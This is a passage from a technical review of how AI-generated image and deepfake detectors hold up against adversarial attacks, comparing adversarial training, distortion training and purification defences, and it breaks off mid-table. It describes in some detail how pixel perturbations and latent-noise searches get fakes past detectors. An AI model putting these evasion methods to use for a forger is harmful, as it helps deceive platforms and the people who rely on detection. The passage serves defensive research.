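The paper attributes the failure to a low signal-to-noise ratio, since an attack disturbs DIRE's reconstruction error far more than LaRE²'s. LaRE² did best on FLUX, where the attack disturbed its features least. This resembles the erased pattern, but the size of a disturbance doesn't show whether the label can still be recovered. DIRE's accuracy on clean images also stayed well above 50%, so it wasn't purely guessing, though it lost some accuracy without gaining any protection. The 90.3% on FLUX is the clearest sign that some fakes carry a cue large enough to train on.

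### The price of robustness in theory

The erased pattern is an extreme case of a more general limit. Pair each fake with a photograph. If the two differ by at most 2ε at every colour value, an attacker with budget ε can turn both into the picture halfway between them. The detector gives that picture a single answer, which is wrong for one of the two. If a share q of all possible pairs is this close, then

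accuracy under attack ≤ 1 − q/2.

With every pair in reach, the ceiling is 50%. With 40% in reach, it is 80%.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) analyses a classifier that can use one strong cue, which is right with probability p, and many weak cues that each lean slightly towards the right answer. Combining the weak cues gives nearly perfect accuracy, but a small perturbation reverses them all. The paper proves that a classifier with clean error rate δ has at most δ · p / (1 − p) accuracy under attack. If the strong cue is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95% with or without the attack.

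The theory predicts a modest loss of clean accuracy when a strong cue exists. The limit shrinks to δ only when p falls to 0.5 and the strong cue is useless, as in the erased-signal example. A drop from 99.89% to 50.63% is far beyond the usual trade-off, so either fake detection has almost no strong cue or training failed to find it.

Ordinary image classifiers also tend to become easier to attack as they become more accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet. On its fitted curve, the change per colour value that an attack needs shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The paper suggests that telling similar classes apart, such as breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to fine detail, which an attacker can exploit. Telling a photograph from a good fake requires even more of this sensitivity.

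Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a limit for an attacker who adds random noise to a picture and removes it with a diffusion model. They proved it for watermark detectors:

missed watermarks + false alarms ≥ 1 − erf(s / (2√2)), with s = √ᾱ · W / √(1 − ᾱ).

Both terms on the left are error rates. W is the smallest average distance the unmarked pictures would have to move to become the marked ones. The number ᾱ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (pure noise), and erf is the error function from statistics. In effect, s is the distance between the two groups in units of the added noise. The two error rates must add up to at least 5% at s = 4, 32% at s = 2, and 62% at s = 1.

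Saberi and colleagues extend the argument to detectors that classify pictures as real or generated. They find that such a detector can be accurate or robust but not both, and that the tradeoff worsens as fakes become more like photographs. This supports the general idea that an attack can erase the signal a detector relies on. It doesn't show how accurate and robust a detector could be against any particular generator, because nobody knows how much that generator's pictures as a whole differ from photographs as a whole.

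### Where training worked: faces

Hardening worked for Sun and colleagues when they trained on all five of their face collections. A vision transformer did slightly better than their ResNet-50, scoring 75.8% on attacked SDFace images and at least 97.8% on the other four collections. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and learned slowly.

The same training method failed on other subjects. On ImageNet photographs and diffusion fakes of the same kinds of object, the ResNet's clean accuracy fell from 99.28% to 67.62%, and its accuracy under attack was also 67.62%. Sun and colleagues report that the detector was giving the same answer for every image. They tested a second collection, Artifact, but the ResNet's four figures for it are identical to those for the LFW faces in another experiment, probably because of a copying error.

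Since the recipe was the same, the images seem to have caused the difference. Sun and colleagues argue that faces follow a fixed layout, which makes a generator's inconsistencies easier to find, while ImageNet's backgrounds, lighting and objects vary too much for the network to learn common features.

Another explanation fits their results at least as well. Each face collection contains only photographs or only fakes, so a detector can succeed by learning differences between the collections, such as framing, lighting or sharpness. An attacker limited to small changes can't alter a portrait's framing. The detector hardened on LFW and SFHQ behaved as if it had learned such differences, calling nearly all CelebA photographs fake. ProGAN's fakes and their matching photographs show the same 20 kinds of object, and both halves of GenImage cover ImageNet's classes, so a detector trained on either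 has fewer such differences to learn.

### Where training worked: a frozen detector with four answers

The method in the 2026 paper by Zhang, Diao and colleagues avoids the collapse by keeping the trained detector's features fixed and replacing only the final layer. The new layer classifies each image as a clean photograph, clean fake, attacked photograph or attacked fake.

The new part is a mixture of experts, which combines several small networks. For features z it computes

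H(z) = E_shared(z) + Σ Gᵢ(z) · Eᵢ(z),

where each of the eight specialist networks Eᵢ can adapt to a different kind of attack, G decides how much weight each one gets for this picture, and E_shared always takes part. For every training batch, the method picks an attack and its settings at random and computes new perturbations. Another loss term keeps the outputs for an attacked picture close to those for its original.

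The researchers applied the method to six detectors on ProGAN images. Four of the results, with the last three columns showing the hardened detectors under attack:

| Detector | Clean, before | Clean, after | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99.8% | 88.2% | 83.5% | 71.9% | 60.9% |
| NPR | 99.9% | 92.5% | 89.4% | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| UnivFD | 99.6% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 76.9% | 61.3% |
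| Effort | 99.0% | 91.2% | 76.0% | 71.7% | 64.8% |

These results are much better than those of full adversarial training, but they are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who adapts. UnivFD was right more often under PGD than without any attack. The gap was wider when it was trained on ProGAN and tested on Stable Diffusion images, with 80.1% accuracy under PGD and 68.1% on clean images. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so the best attack should never raise accuracy, which means PGD was not finding it. The detector had probably learned to recognise the noise that PGD leaves behind.

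The results of varying the mixture of training attacks support the same conclusion. When the researchers trained CNNSpot's new layer only on attacks that push the loss as high as possible, the detector was right on 95.9% of images under PGD but only 54.0% under AutoAttack. When they trained it only on attacks that stop near the detector's threshold, the figures were 35.5% and 21.8%.

The tests may also have been milder than those of 2025. The ordinary CNNSpot was still right on 21% of ProGAN images under PGD and 50% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0% under both in the earlier paper. Giving the detector four possible answers also creates a loophole in testing, because an attack that only tries to move a picture out of the class "clean fake" may push it into "attacked fake", which is still the right verdict. A forger would aim for "clean photograph". The researchers acknowledge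 that a strong adaptive attack can move a fake's features into the region of clean photographs, and that their method then protects poorly.

### Which differences matter

| | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Sun and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | ProGAN, GenImage | Five face collections | ProGAN |
| What training changes | The detector | The whole network, starting from ImageNet weights | Only a new final part |
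| Mixture | Attacked images only, in PGD training | Clean and attacked equally | Clean and attacked equally, with separate labels |
| Training budget | 8/255, and down to 1/255 for CNNSpot | No figure in the main text | Random within a range |
| Training attacks | Fresh PGD | Fresh PGD | Fresh, of several types |
| Test attacks | Six, including AutoAttack | PGD | Seven, including AutoAttack |
| Clean accuracy afterwards | Mostly 50% to 58% | 82.5% to 99.99% (ResNet-50) | 84.7% to 96.6% |
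| Accuracy under PGD | 0% to 52% | 70.8% to 99.98% (ResNet-50) | 76.0% to 96.6% |

Differences in how fresh the attacks were can't explain the conflict, because all three studies computed new attacks during training. Starting weights alone probably can't either, since Sun and colleagues started from ImageNet weights both when their method worked on faces and when it failed on objects. A bigger problem is that we don't know their attack budget. If it was much smaller than 8/255, their success on faces could be due as much to the budget as to the pictures.

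In the 2026 paper, freezing the features is the most likely reason that the detector stayed accurate on clean images. Full adversarial training has to find a cue that withstands the attack before the network learns anything, while the frozen detector already separates clean photographs from clean fakes. The frozen detector's accuracy under attack may come mostly from recognising attack noise, which a careful enough attacker could avoid leaving.

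Running the 2025 recipe on the five face collections, and both recipes on faces with matching content, would show how much of the conflict comes from the data. The matched faces could be photographs paired with copies rebuilt by a generator's autoencoder. If the hardened detectors work on the original collections but collapse on the matched pairs, they had learned to tell the collections apart.

Nobody knows how large a real generator's traces are, so it takes a different experiment to tell whether the attack erased them or training failed. Researchers could make artificial fakes by adding a fixed pattern of known size to half of a set of photographs. With a pattern of 20/255 and an attack budget of 8/255 for both real and fake images, a gap of 4/255 always remains, so a detector that withstands the attack exists. If PGD training still stalls at a loss of 0.69, the problem is the training,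 and using a larger network, starting from a finished detector or gradually increasing the budget might fix it. If training succeeds there and collapses only once the budget reaches half the size of the pattern, an erased signal becomes the better explanation for the collapse on ProGAN and GenImage, and no change to the training recipe would help at that budget.

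## Training on blurred, compressed, edited and regenerated fakes

In the experiments that collapsed, the simulated attacker could change each pixel value separately. Other attackers can only blur a face, generate a different picture or edit a photograph, and any trace that step doesn't affect stays in the image. Researchers who train on these images usually want a detector that catches fakes from generators it wasn't trained on, or one that still works after a platform has shrunk and compressed the picture. Most of this work doesn't test resistance to deliberate pixel perturbations, which is a separate goal.

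### A generator that learns where to blur

An early example is *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* (Wang, Guo and Zuo, 2021), which trains a detector against an opponent that blurs away fine artefacts in face forgeries. Wang, Guo and Zuo reasoned that these artefacts are easy to detect but specific to one forgery method, so blurring them makes the detector learn something more general.

The strength of the blur differs from pixel to pixel. Each new value is a weighted average of the 9 × 9 pixels around the old one, with the weights

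G(u, v) = 1 / (2πσ²) · exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²).

Here u and v are the distances from the centre in pixels, and σ sets the strength of the blur. A pixel's old value contributes about 16% of its new value at σ = 1 and about 4% at σ = 2. As σ approaches zero, the picture approaches the original.

In the simplest version, one gradient step sets σ for every pixel, much as in FGSM. In the stronger version, a second network G learns to produce the blur:

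min over the detector, max over G, of the sum of [L(f(x), y) + L(f(G(x)), y)].

The detector scores both the original and the blurred picture. Training changes the weights of the blurring network, G, to raise the detector's loss on blurred pictures, and changes the detector's weights to lower its loss on both. A single G would have to classify a picture as real or fake before it could mislead the detector, so the researchers used separate blurring networks for photographs and fakes, which gave better results.

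If the blur erased every trace of forgery, the detector would have nothing to learn from. The researchers expect training to stop short of that, with the blur hiding only the most obvious artefacts. On the forgery method it was trained on, their detector's AUC barely changed, at 0.987 compared with 0.988 before.

They trained an EfficientNet, a standard image-recognition network, on one of the four forgery methods in FaceForensics++. The first column below is the average AUC on five test sets made with other forgery methods. For the other columns, they trained the detector on uncompressed video and tested it on compressed video.

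| Training | Other forgery methods | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.641 | 0.664 | 0.560 |
| Random blur | 0.643 | 0.776 | 0.592 |
| Random JPEG compression | 0.642 | 0.951 | 0.680 |
| FGSM perturbations | 0.679 | 0.665 | 0.564 |
| Learned blur, two networks | 0.709 | 0.959 | 0.722 |
| Learned blur and FGSM | 0.723 | 0.958 | 0.710 |

Most of the gain on compressed video comes from training on any compressed or blurred images, since plain JPEG compression does nearly as well as the learned blur. On other forgery methods, random blur and compression made almost no difference, while attacks aimed at the detector's current weaknesses helped modestly. On FaceSwap, one of the five methods, the AUC was still only 0.49 with the learned blur. Wang, Guo and Zuo also used their blur as an attack, but only against networks trained on ImageNet. They did not test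 the hardened detectors against pixel attacks.

### Searching the starting noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise, which determines the final picture if the prompt and settings are fixed. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, suspected that detectors learn patterns left by this noise. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier to identify the random seed used to make an image, so the noise leaves traces. A detector that relied on them would do well on the generator it was trained on and badly on others.

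To test this, they searched for starting noise that leads to undetected pictures:

1. Choose a prompt, such as "photo of a goldfish", and draw random noise. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 this is 16,384 numbers.
2. Generate the picture in 35 denoising steps and give it to the detector.
3. Use backpropagation through the detector and all 35 steps to find how each number in the noise affects the detector's loss.
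4. Shift the noise slightly in the direction that makes the picture look more real to the detector, and generate the picture again.
5. Stop when the detector's probability of "fake" falls below 50%, or after 100 rounds.

Like Carlini and Farid's attack on StyleGAN's inputs, the search needs no perturbation budget. Every result is a picture the generator could have produced, so it still carries the generator's other traces. The researchers collected six undetected pictures for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. Many searches succeeded within about ten rounds, although each needed about 79 gigabytes of graphics memory.

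The searches show that the detectors miss some pictures from the generator they were trained on. They are weaker evidence that the detectors rely on the noise itself, because changing the noise also changes the pose, background and lighting. The noise that produced the missed pictures did not cluster apart from ordinary random noise, so the misses are not limited to one unusual kind of noise.

Zhou and colleagues then continued training the detectors with these 6,000 pictures, labeled fake, added to the original photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes. They attacked only fakes and computed the attacks once, in advance. Their best detector used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. The table gives average accuracy over the eight generators in GenImage, one of which is Stable Diffusion 1.4:

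| Detector | Attacked images in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear layer | None | 79.2% |
| CLIP, training only the linear layer | Noise search | 84.1% |
| CLIP with LoRA | PGD, about 8/255 to 25/255 | 82.3% to 83.1% |
| CLIP with LoRA | Noise search | 94.6% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Noise search | 74.1% |

The table has no row for LoRA trained without attacked images, so the 15-point gain combines the effects of the new pictures and a more flexible detector. The detector in the PGD row also uses LoRA but scores more than 11 points lower, which suggests that the noise-search pictures account for most of the gain. The ResNet-50 improved slightly, but dropped from 99.3% to 84.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself.

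On a new test set of fakes from more recent generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, the best detector caught 96.8% of them. That set contains no photographs, so a detector that called everything fake would score 100%. Chameleon contains both photographs and fakes that human judges had taken for real. The detector recognised 90.2% of its photographs, so it has no general bias towards "fake", but it caught only 33.9% of its fakes.

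Zhou and colleagues also repeated the search against the hardened detectors on 100 ImageNet categories. It succeeded 75% of the time before hardening, 57% after retraining the linear layer and 25% after retraining with LoRA. This is a fairer test than replaying old attacks, because the search used the new detector's weights. But a forger can try again with new noise, and if each attempt had an independent 25% chance, the forger would need four attempts on average. The researchers used pixel attacks only to make training images, and did not test the hardened detector against them or on compressed images.

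### An image editor as the opponent

The noise search attacks one fixed detector, so the attacker never adapts. In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) improve the detector and the attacker in turn. Their detector is a language model with 9 billion parameters that takes a picture, writes out its reasoning and then answers "real" or "fake". The attacker is a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction.

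A round works like this:

1. The editor receives real photographs with instructions and produces several edits of each.
2. A separate scoring model, whose weights stay fixed, rates from 0 to 1 how faithfully each edit follows its instruction.
3. The current detector judges both the original photograph and the edit.
4. The editor earns a reward of 1 if the faithfulness score is at least 0.7 and the detector misjudges at least one of the two pictures. Otherwise it earns 0.
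5. After reinforcement learning on these rewards, the editor makes new versions of a fixed set of photographs.
6. The detector trains on the photographs and their edited versions. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever its reasoning.

Each fake has the same content, composition and size as the photograph it came from, so the detector can't use differences in these to tell fakes from real photographs.

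Requiring faithful edits stops the editor from fooling the detector in the easiest way, which is to change almost nothing. The result would be practically a real photograph but still labelled fake in the training data, so the detector would lose reward for classifying it as real and would learn that realistic pictures are fakes. An editor rewarded only for fooling the detector could also start producing strange images that resemble neither photographs nor useful fakes.

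Bao and colleagues ran one round without the condition. The editor's typical change shrank by 27%, and it followed its instructions less often while fooling the detector slightly more. After the detector trained on these pictures, its accuracy on DeepfakeJudge-Detect, a mixture of photographs and generated or edited pictures, fell from 72.1% to 66.7%. It flagged 95.1% of the fakes but recognised only 38.2% of the photographs as real. The same round with the condition raised accuracy to 76.0%.

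The second test set below, Holmes-Set, contains pictures from ten generators that SPARED never used in training:

| Stage | DeepfakeJudge-Detect | Holmes-Set |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 65.4% | 53.0% |
| After learning from written examples | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Round 1, with the untrained editor | 72.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 2 | 76.0% | 90.2% |
| Round 3 | 79.5% | 92.8% |

On Holmes-Set, the largest gain came in the first round, before the editor had learned anything about the detector. Detecting images from new generators therefore seems to depend mostly on training with matched pairs of photographs and edits. Adapting the editor to the detector mattered more on DeepfakeJudge-Detect, where it added 7.4 points after the first round. Extra training on the first round's edits added at most 2.2 points, and training on fresh photographs edited by the untrained editor added 1.6. When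 the researchers kept the second round's fakes but replaced their source photographs with unrelated ones, accuracy rose by 1.1 points instead of 3.9, so the pairing matters there as well.

Most of the improvement on DeepfakeJudge-Detect was on photographs with a small edited area, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 82.5%. The original language model already recognised 95.3% of the fully generated pictures. The final detector still misjudged almost 30% of real photographs, which is far too many for a filter on ordinary uploads. Progress also varied by generator, and in the last round accuracy on pictures from Janus fell from 86.5% to 73.1%. Bao and colleagues blame the all-or-nothing reward, which can't keep the difficulty balanced between kinds of fake.

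They report no tests on compressed or blurred pictures and none against pixel attacks. Even a detector that points out an impossible shadow or a smartphone in a 1930s street processes the picture with a neural network, which an attacker could target with the usual invisible pixel changes.

### Training for ordinary handling

Developers who only need a detector to survive resizing and compression can damage their training images at random. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested the limits of this approach. The organisers collected 108,750 photographs and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. They wrote the prompts for the fakes from descriptions of the photographs, and matched the two groups in image size and JPEG quality to remove shortcuts found in earlier datasets.

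Half of the test images went through one to five distortions in a row, drawn at random from a list that included blur, noise, cropping and repeated compression. The organisers used 36 types of distortion over the whole contest and held some back for the final tests, along with many of the newest generators. Twenty teams submitted valid solutions. These are the average AUCs of five of them on the two final test sets:

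| Team | Undistorted images | Distorted images | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 | Six DINOv3 networks |
| Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 | Two DINOv3 networks with 7 billion parameters each |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 | EVA-CLIP with paired training |
| vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 | SigLIP2, with distortions on every training image |
| Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 | One DINOv3 network |

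DINOv3, like the DINOv2 network that partly resisted PGD earlier, learned from images without labels. The first two teams both used very large networks and added many images of their own. MICV trained on millions of images, including some from commercial generators. Ant International prepared its training images at four levels of damage, from none to six distortions in a row, and found that larger networks and higher resolution consistently helped. But its detector needs 78 gigabytes of memory and processes only about two images per second on a high-end graphics card.

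Shallow Real did nearly as well as the winners on undistorted images but came ninth on distorted ones, so a developer can't infer one score from the other. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, on face swaps and reenactments, in which a very similar detector from the same team came first, with an AUC of 0.917 on a hidden test set. Ant International had the highest score on the public test set, 0.923, but dropped to 0.869 on the hidden one, which added another forgery method and two unusual distortions. Some of what detectors learn from such training therefore seems to be specific to the distortions and forgeries that their developers expected.

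### Pairing each image with a damaged copy

A developer who simply mixes clean and damaged images asks the detector to classify each one correctly, but not to treat two copies of the same picture alike. The third-placed team added that requirement. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with LoRA-based Pairwise Training*, put each clean image x and a distorted copy x̂ in the same training batch and used the loss

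L(f(x), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x), f(x̂)) + 0.25 · ‖h(x) − h′(x̂)‖².

The first term measures errors on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the detector's answers on the clean and distorted copies differ. The last term compares the internal features h of the two copies, after a small extra network has corrected those of the distorted copy. The first two terms have the same form as in TRADES, except that TRADES searches for the worst nearby copy of the image and this method draws a distorted copy at random.

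A CLIP network trained on a mix of clean and damaged images reached an AUC of 0.879 on the contest's public test images. The term that compares answers raised it to 0.881, and the one that compares features raised it to 0.893. The gains were larger from adding two datasets and slightly changing the simulated distortions, which raised the AUC to 0.927, and from switching to the larger EVA-CLIP network, which raised it to 0.952.

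The team also trained the method on ProGAN images alone and tested it on eight generators, most of them GANs. Under heavy JPEG compression, at quality 50, the gaps between the detectors were much wider than on clean images:

| Detector | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 91.8% | 50.2% |
| Effort | 97.2% | 60.3% |
| RINE | 95.4% | 81.5% |
| Paired training | 96.0% | 90.4% |

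This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the detectors also use different networks and different distortions in training. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a similar loss. Across nine generators and eight kinds of degradation, average accuracy on degraded images rose by 9.1 percentage points, and by 15.7 to 17.9 points under JPEG compression. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 points. This gain is hard to compare with the 1.4 points of AUC from pairing in the contest, because a better-placed threshold can raise accuracy without changing the AUC.

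### Three kinds of gain

| Training | New generators or forgery methods | Degraded images | Pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blur | AUC from 0.641 to 0.709 | AUC from 0.664 to 0.959 | Not tested |
| Noise search, CLIP with LoRA | Accuracy from 79.2% to 94.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SPARED | Accuracy from 65.7% to 92.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Best contest entry | AUC 0.997 | AUC 0.972 | Not tested |
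| Paired training | AUC from 0.879 to 0.893 on a mixture of new generators and degraded images | Included in the previous figure | Not tested |

The starting points and test sets differ too much to rank the methods. The last column matters most for stopping a deliberate forger. The contest's distortions included perturbations designed to erase watermarks, but nobody designed perturbations against the entrants' detectors. The UESTC team included adversarial attacks among its training images and came sixth, but its result doesn't show what effect the attacks had.

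Doing well on damaged images doesn't imply resistance to pixel attacks. The detector that Carlini and Farid attacked coped well with blur and JPEG compression, yet pixel changes of 1/255 defeated it. An attack's changes add up, while random noise mostly cancels out. Resistance to pixel attacks doesn't help much with other images either. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, training on PGD images added at most four points of accuracy on GenImage, and the FGSM-trained detector of 2021 did no better on compressed video than an ordinary one.

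Hopf and colleagues warn that forgers may damage a picture on purpose to get it past a detector. Both contests drew the distortions at random, so their scores are averages, while a forger could try several combinations and upload the version that works best. Xia and colleagues plan to train against the distortions that hurt the detector most, which would extend the blurring game of 2021 to the whole range of ordinary image processing. The winning detector's AUC of 0.972 is a good estimate of its performance on pictures that a platform happens to damage, but it is probably too high for pictures that a forger has damaged to fool it.

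## Hardening without training on attacked images

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and it can leave a fake-image detector no better than chance, so several groups have tried other defences. Some start from features that other researchers have already hardened, or from statistics that current attacks don't change. Others leave the detector as it is and check each incoming image or the detector's verdict on it. Most of these defences have been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them, so their results usually look better than those of adversarial training.

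### Two defences from 2020

Gandhi and Jain, whose attacks cut two standard networks to between 0% and 7.5% on fakes, also tried two defences. Lipschitz regularisation penalises a network during training if small pixel changes move its output a lot. It adds this term to the ordinary loss:

λ / (C · N) · Σ ‖∇ₓZᵢ(x)‖².

Zᵢ is the logit for class i, C is the number of classes, N is the number of pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the toy linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights, so the penalty shrinks them. As with adversarial training, the penalty helps only if it also makes the network rely on different cues.

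They trained ResNet-18 with four values of λ. On average, the share of FGSM-attacked fakes it caught rose from 7.5% to 12.5% when the attacker had its weights, and from 20.8% to 31.5% when the attacker used VGG-16 as a surrogate. Against a white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, the best of the four networks caught 2.2%. In the surrogate test, the networks caught 42.2%, 17.8%, 53.2% and 12.8% as λ rose from 5 to 5,000. This irregular pattern suggests that much of the gain is chance variation between training runs.

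The other defence, Deep Image Prior (DIP), tries to remove the perturbation before the detector classifies the image. For each image, a new convolutional network starts from random weights and learns to reproduce that image. The network learns natural shapes before fine noise, so Gandhi and Jain stopped it after 6,000 steps and gave its output to the detector. Because the output was slightly blurry, they had also trained the detector on blurred images.

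In a test of DIP on 100 images, the detector correctly classified 38 of the 40 attacked fakes that had previously fooled it, and 59 of the other 60 images. But only ten of the 100 were photographs, so a detector that called everything fake would have been right 90% of the time. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the defended detector labeled three of the ten photographs as fake, and a more lenient threshold reduced this to one. Each image took about 30 minutes to process on a graphics card, so 1,000 uploads would take one card about three weeks.

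### Borrowing a hardened feature extractor

UnivFD is a single linear layer on top of CLIP, so a developer can replace CLIP without redesigning the detector. Mavali and colleagues replaced it with RobustCLIP, which other researchers had made by continuing CLIP's training on attacked images. That training uses PGD to find an attacked copy x′ of each image x and then reduces

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²,

where φ stands for CLIP's features. It needs no labels and no fakes, because its only goal is to keep the features steady. Mavali and colleagues took two versions, hardened at 2/255 and 4/255, and trained a new linear layer on each with the same images as before. They then ran their strongest surrogate attack, the ensemble with random resizing, at 8/255. These are the average AUCs over their three image sets:

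| Feature extractor | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, medium processing | Attacked, heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.557 |
| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.746 |

This is a large gain for a loss of three to seven points of clean AUC, but it is uneven across datasets. The 4/255 version scored 0.911 under attack on the GPT-4o images but 0.583 on the harder Chameleon set, where it scored only 0.665 even without an attack.

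Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea against a white-box attacker in the 2025 paper that documented the collapse of adversarial training. The hardened detector classified 81.0% of unattacked ProGAN images correctly, compared with 98.8% for ordinary CLIP. It classified 3.4% correctly under PGD at 8/255 and about 2% under AutoAttack. On GenImage, it classified 79.8% correctly without an attack, 11% under PGD and 8% under AutoAttack.

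The two results are compatible because the attackers differ. Mavali and colleagues built their perturbations on other detectors, and the strongest surrogate against UnivFD shared its CLIP features. Replacing CLIP removes that similarity. In the toy model of transfer, a perturbation of 8/255 lowers the logit by 9.4 × (2p − 1), where p is the share of weights whose signs the surrogate matches. If the new features bring p close to 0.5, a transferred attack barely lowers the logit. An attacker with the detector's own weights always has p = 1, so the logit drops by the full 9.4.

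Results from the attack that directly queried the target support this explanation. After up to 500 queries per picture, the average AUC was 0.829 with ordinary CLIP, 0.842 with the 2/255 version of RobustCLIP and 0.808 with the 4/255 version, so RobustCLIP made little difference. RobustCLIP's weights are public, so a forger who suspects that a platform uses them can add RobustCLIP to the surrogates. Mavali and colleagues do not describe testing this, and they present the defence as a preliminary demonstration.

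Two results from Zhang and colleagues need caution. The hardened detector was right on about 77% of ProGAN images under the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though that attack could change pixels by any amount. PGD fooled the detector on nearly every image with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, so the Carlini-Wagner search must have stopped too early. The 2/255 and 4/255 versions of the detector have identical clean accuracy on both datasets, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks and may mean that one set of weights was tested twice.

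Neither group tested the detectors at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets RobustCLIP was designed for, so how well it protects them within those budgets is still unknown.

### Statistics that the attack leaves alone

Abdullah and colleagues (2024) published an attack that changes the image generator rather than adding noise to a finished picture. The attacker adjusts the weights of a face generator until its pictures both match a text prompt, such as "a smiling face", and fool a surrogate detector. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent detectors on such pictures. Six were right between 48.7% and 66.0% of the time. The best, D³, was right 81.9% of the time. It compares the CLIP features of a picture with those of a copy cut into shuffled patches.

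Shahjahan and colleagues changed the detectors in three ways, and did not train them on attacked images:

- They shuffle and rotate patches of the picture, so that the detector can't rely on the overall scene.
- They run a denoising network and use the noise residual, which contains little of the picture's content.
- They summarise frequency strengths by four statistics: mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis.

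Kurtosis is the average of ((v − μ) / σ)⁴ over a set of values v with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is 3 for a bell curve and rises quickly when a few values are extreme. Suppose 1,000 frequency strengths follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Replacing two of them with spikes of +10 and −10 leaves the mean the same and raises the variance to about 1.2, but it raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 16. Upsampling in a generator leaves such spikes. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that the attack changes a picture's content and simpler statistics but leaves the spikes, because the generator's design stays the same.

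They added the frequency statistics to five older detectors. The table gives the loss of recall, the share of fakes caught, when the attacker uses a CLIP network as the surrogate:

| Detector | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| DCT | 88.4% | 9.8% |
| CNNSpot | 70.9% | 15.0% |
| Resynthesis | 74.0% | 24.9% |
| DE-FAKE | 40.5% | 11.6% |
| Patch-Forensics | 72.8% | 58.6% |

For DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics, the "before" figures come from the researchers' own reruns, which differed from the originally published figures by up to 50 percentage points.

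With all three changes, D³'s average accuracy over seven sets of attacked images rose from 80.1% to 93.4%. Part of the gain may come from the training data, because the new version trained on ordinary fakes from the same face generator that the attack uses, while the original D³ kept its published weights.

Shahjahan and colleagues credit kurtosis for the improvement, because accuracy on one of the sets was 85.3% with the mean alone, 79.0% after they added variance, 79.6% after they added skewness, and 97.2% with all four statistics. This explanation doesn't work for D³ as the paper describes it, because each statistic is computed from only three numbers, one for each branch of the detector (the picture, its shuffled copy and its noise residual). The kurtosis of any three numbers that are not all equal is exactly 1.5, so it carries no information. The jump must have another cause, possibly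 variation between training runs. This objection doesn't apply to the five older detectors, whose statistics cover many frequency values.

The main weakness is that an attacker can also match the statistics the defence relies on. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues made the attack match the kurtosis of real photographs, and the improved DCT detector lost about 30% of its recall. On RAID, the collection of pixel attacks, their version of D³ raised average precision only from 0.857 to 0.873. They left RAID out of the main tests because its pictures are of lower quality, measuring more than three times as far from real photographs as those by Abdullah and colleagues. The defence is therefore untested against invisible pixel changes from an attacker who has its weights, though the exclusion reflects a reasonable view of what a careful forger would upload.

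### Filtering the picture

DIP was an early example of purification, or filtering a picture to remove any perturbation before classifying it. DiffPure, a later method, adds random noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the same procedure that Saberi and colleagues analysed as an attack. When Zhang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of CNNSpot, accuracy on ProGAN images was about 54% under each of their six attacks and 53.4% with no attack. Without DiffPure, the detector's accuracy on unattacked images was 99.9%. DiffPure probably removed the generator's traces along with the perturbation, since both are small changes to the pixels.

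A filter can also serve as a test. If a light filter changes the detector's answer a great deal, the answer probably depended on fragile noise. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tried this after entering the ImageCLEF 2026 deepfake contest, for which they had made 1,002 attacked fakes of their own. They replaced each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it and measured

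|f(T(x)) − f(x)|,

where T is the filter and f is the detector's logit. For a linear layer on CLIP, the logit moved by 31 on average for attacked images and by 0.85 for real ones.

They compared six detectors that all use CLIP but adapt it in different ways. The best signal came from EFFORT, which retrains a residual part of CLIP's weights. The table gives the chance that a random attacked image moves the logit more than a random clean one:

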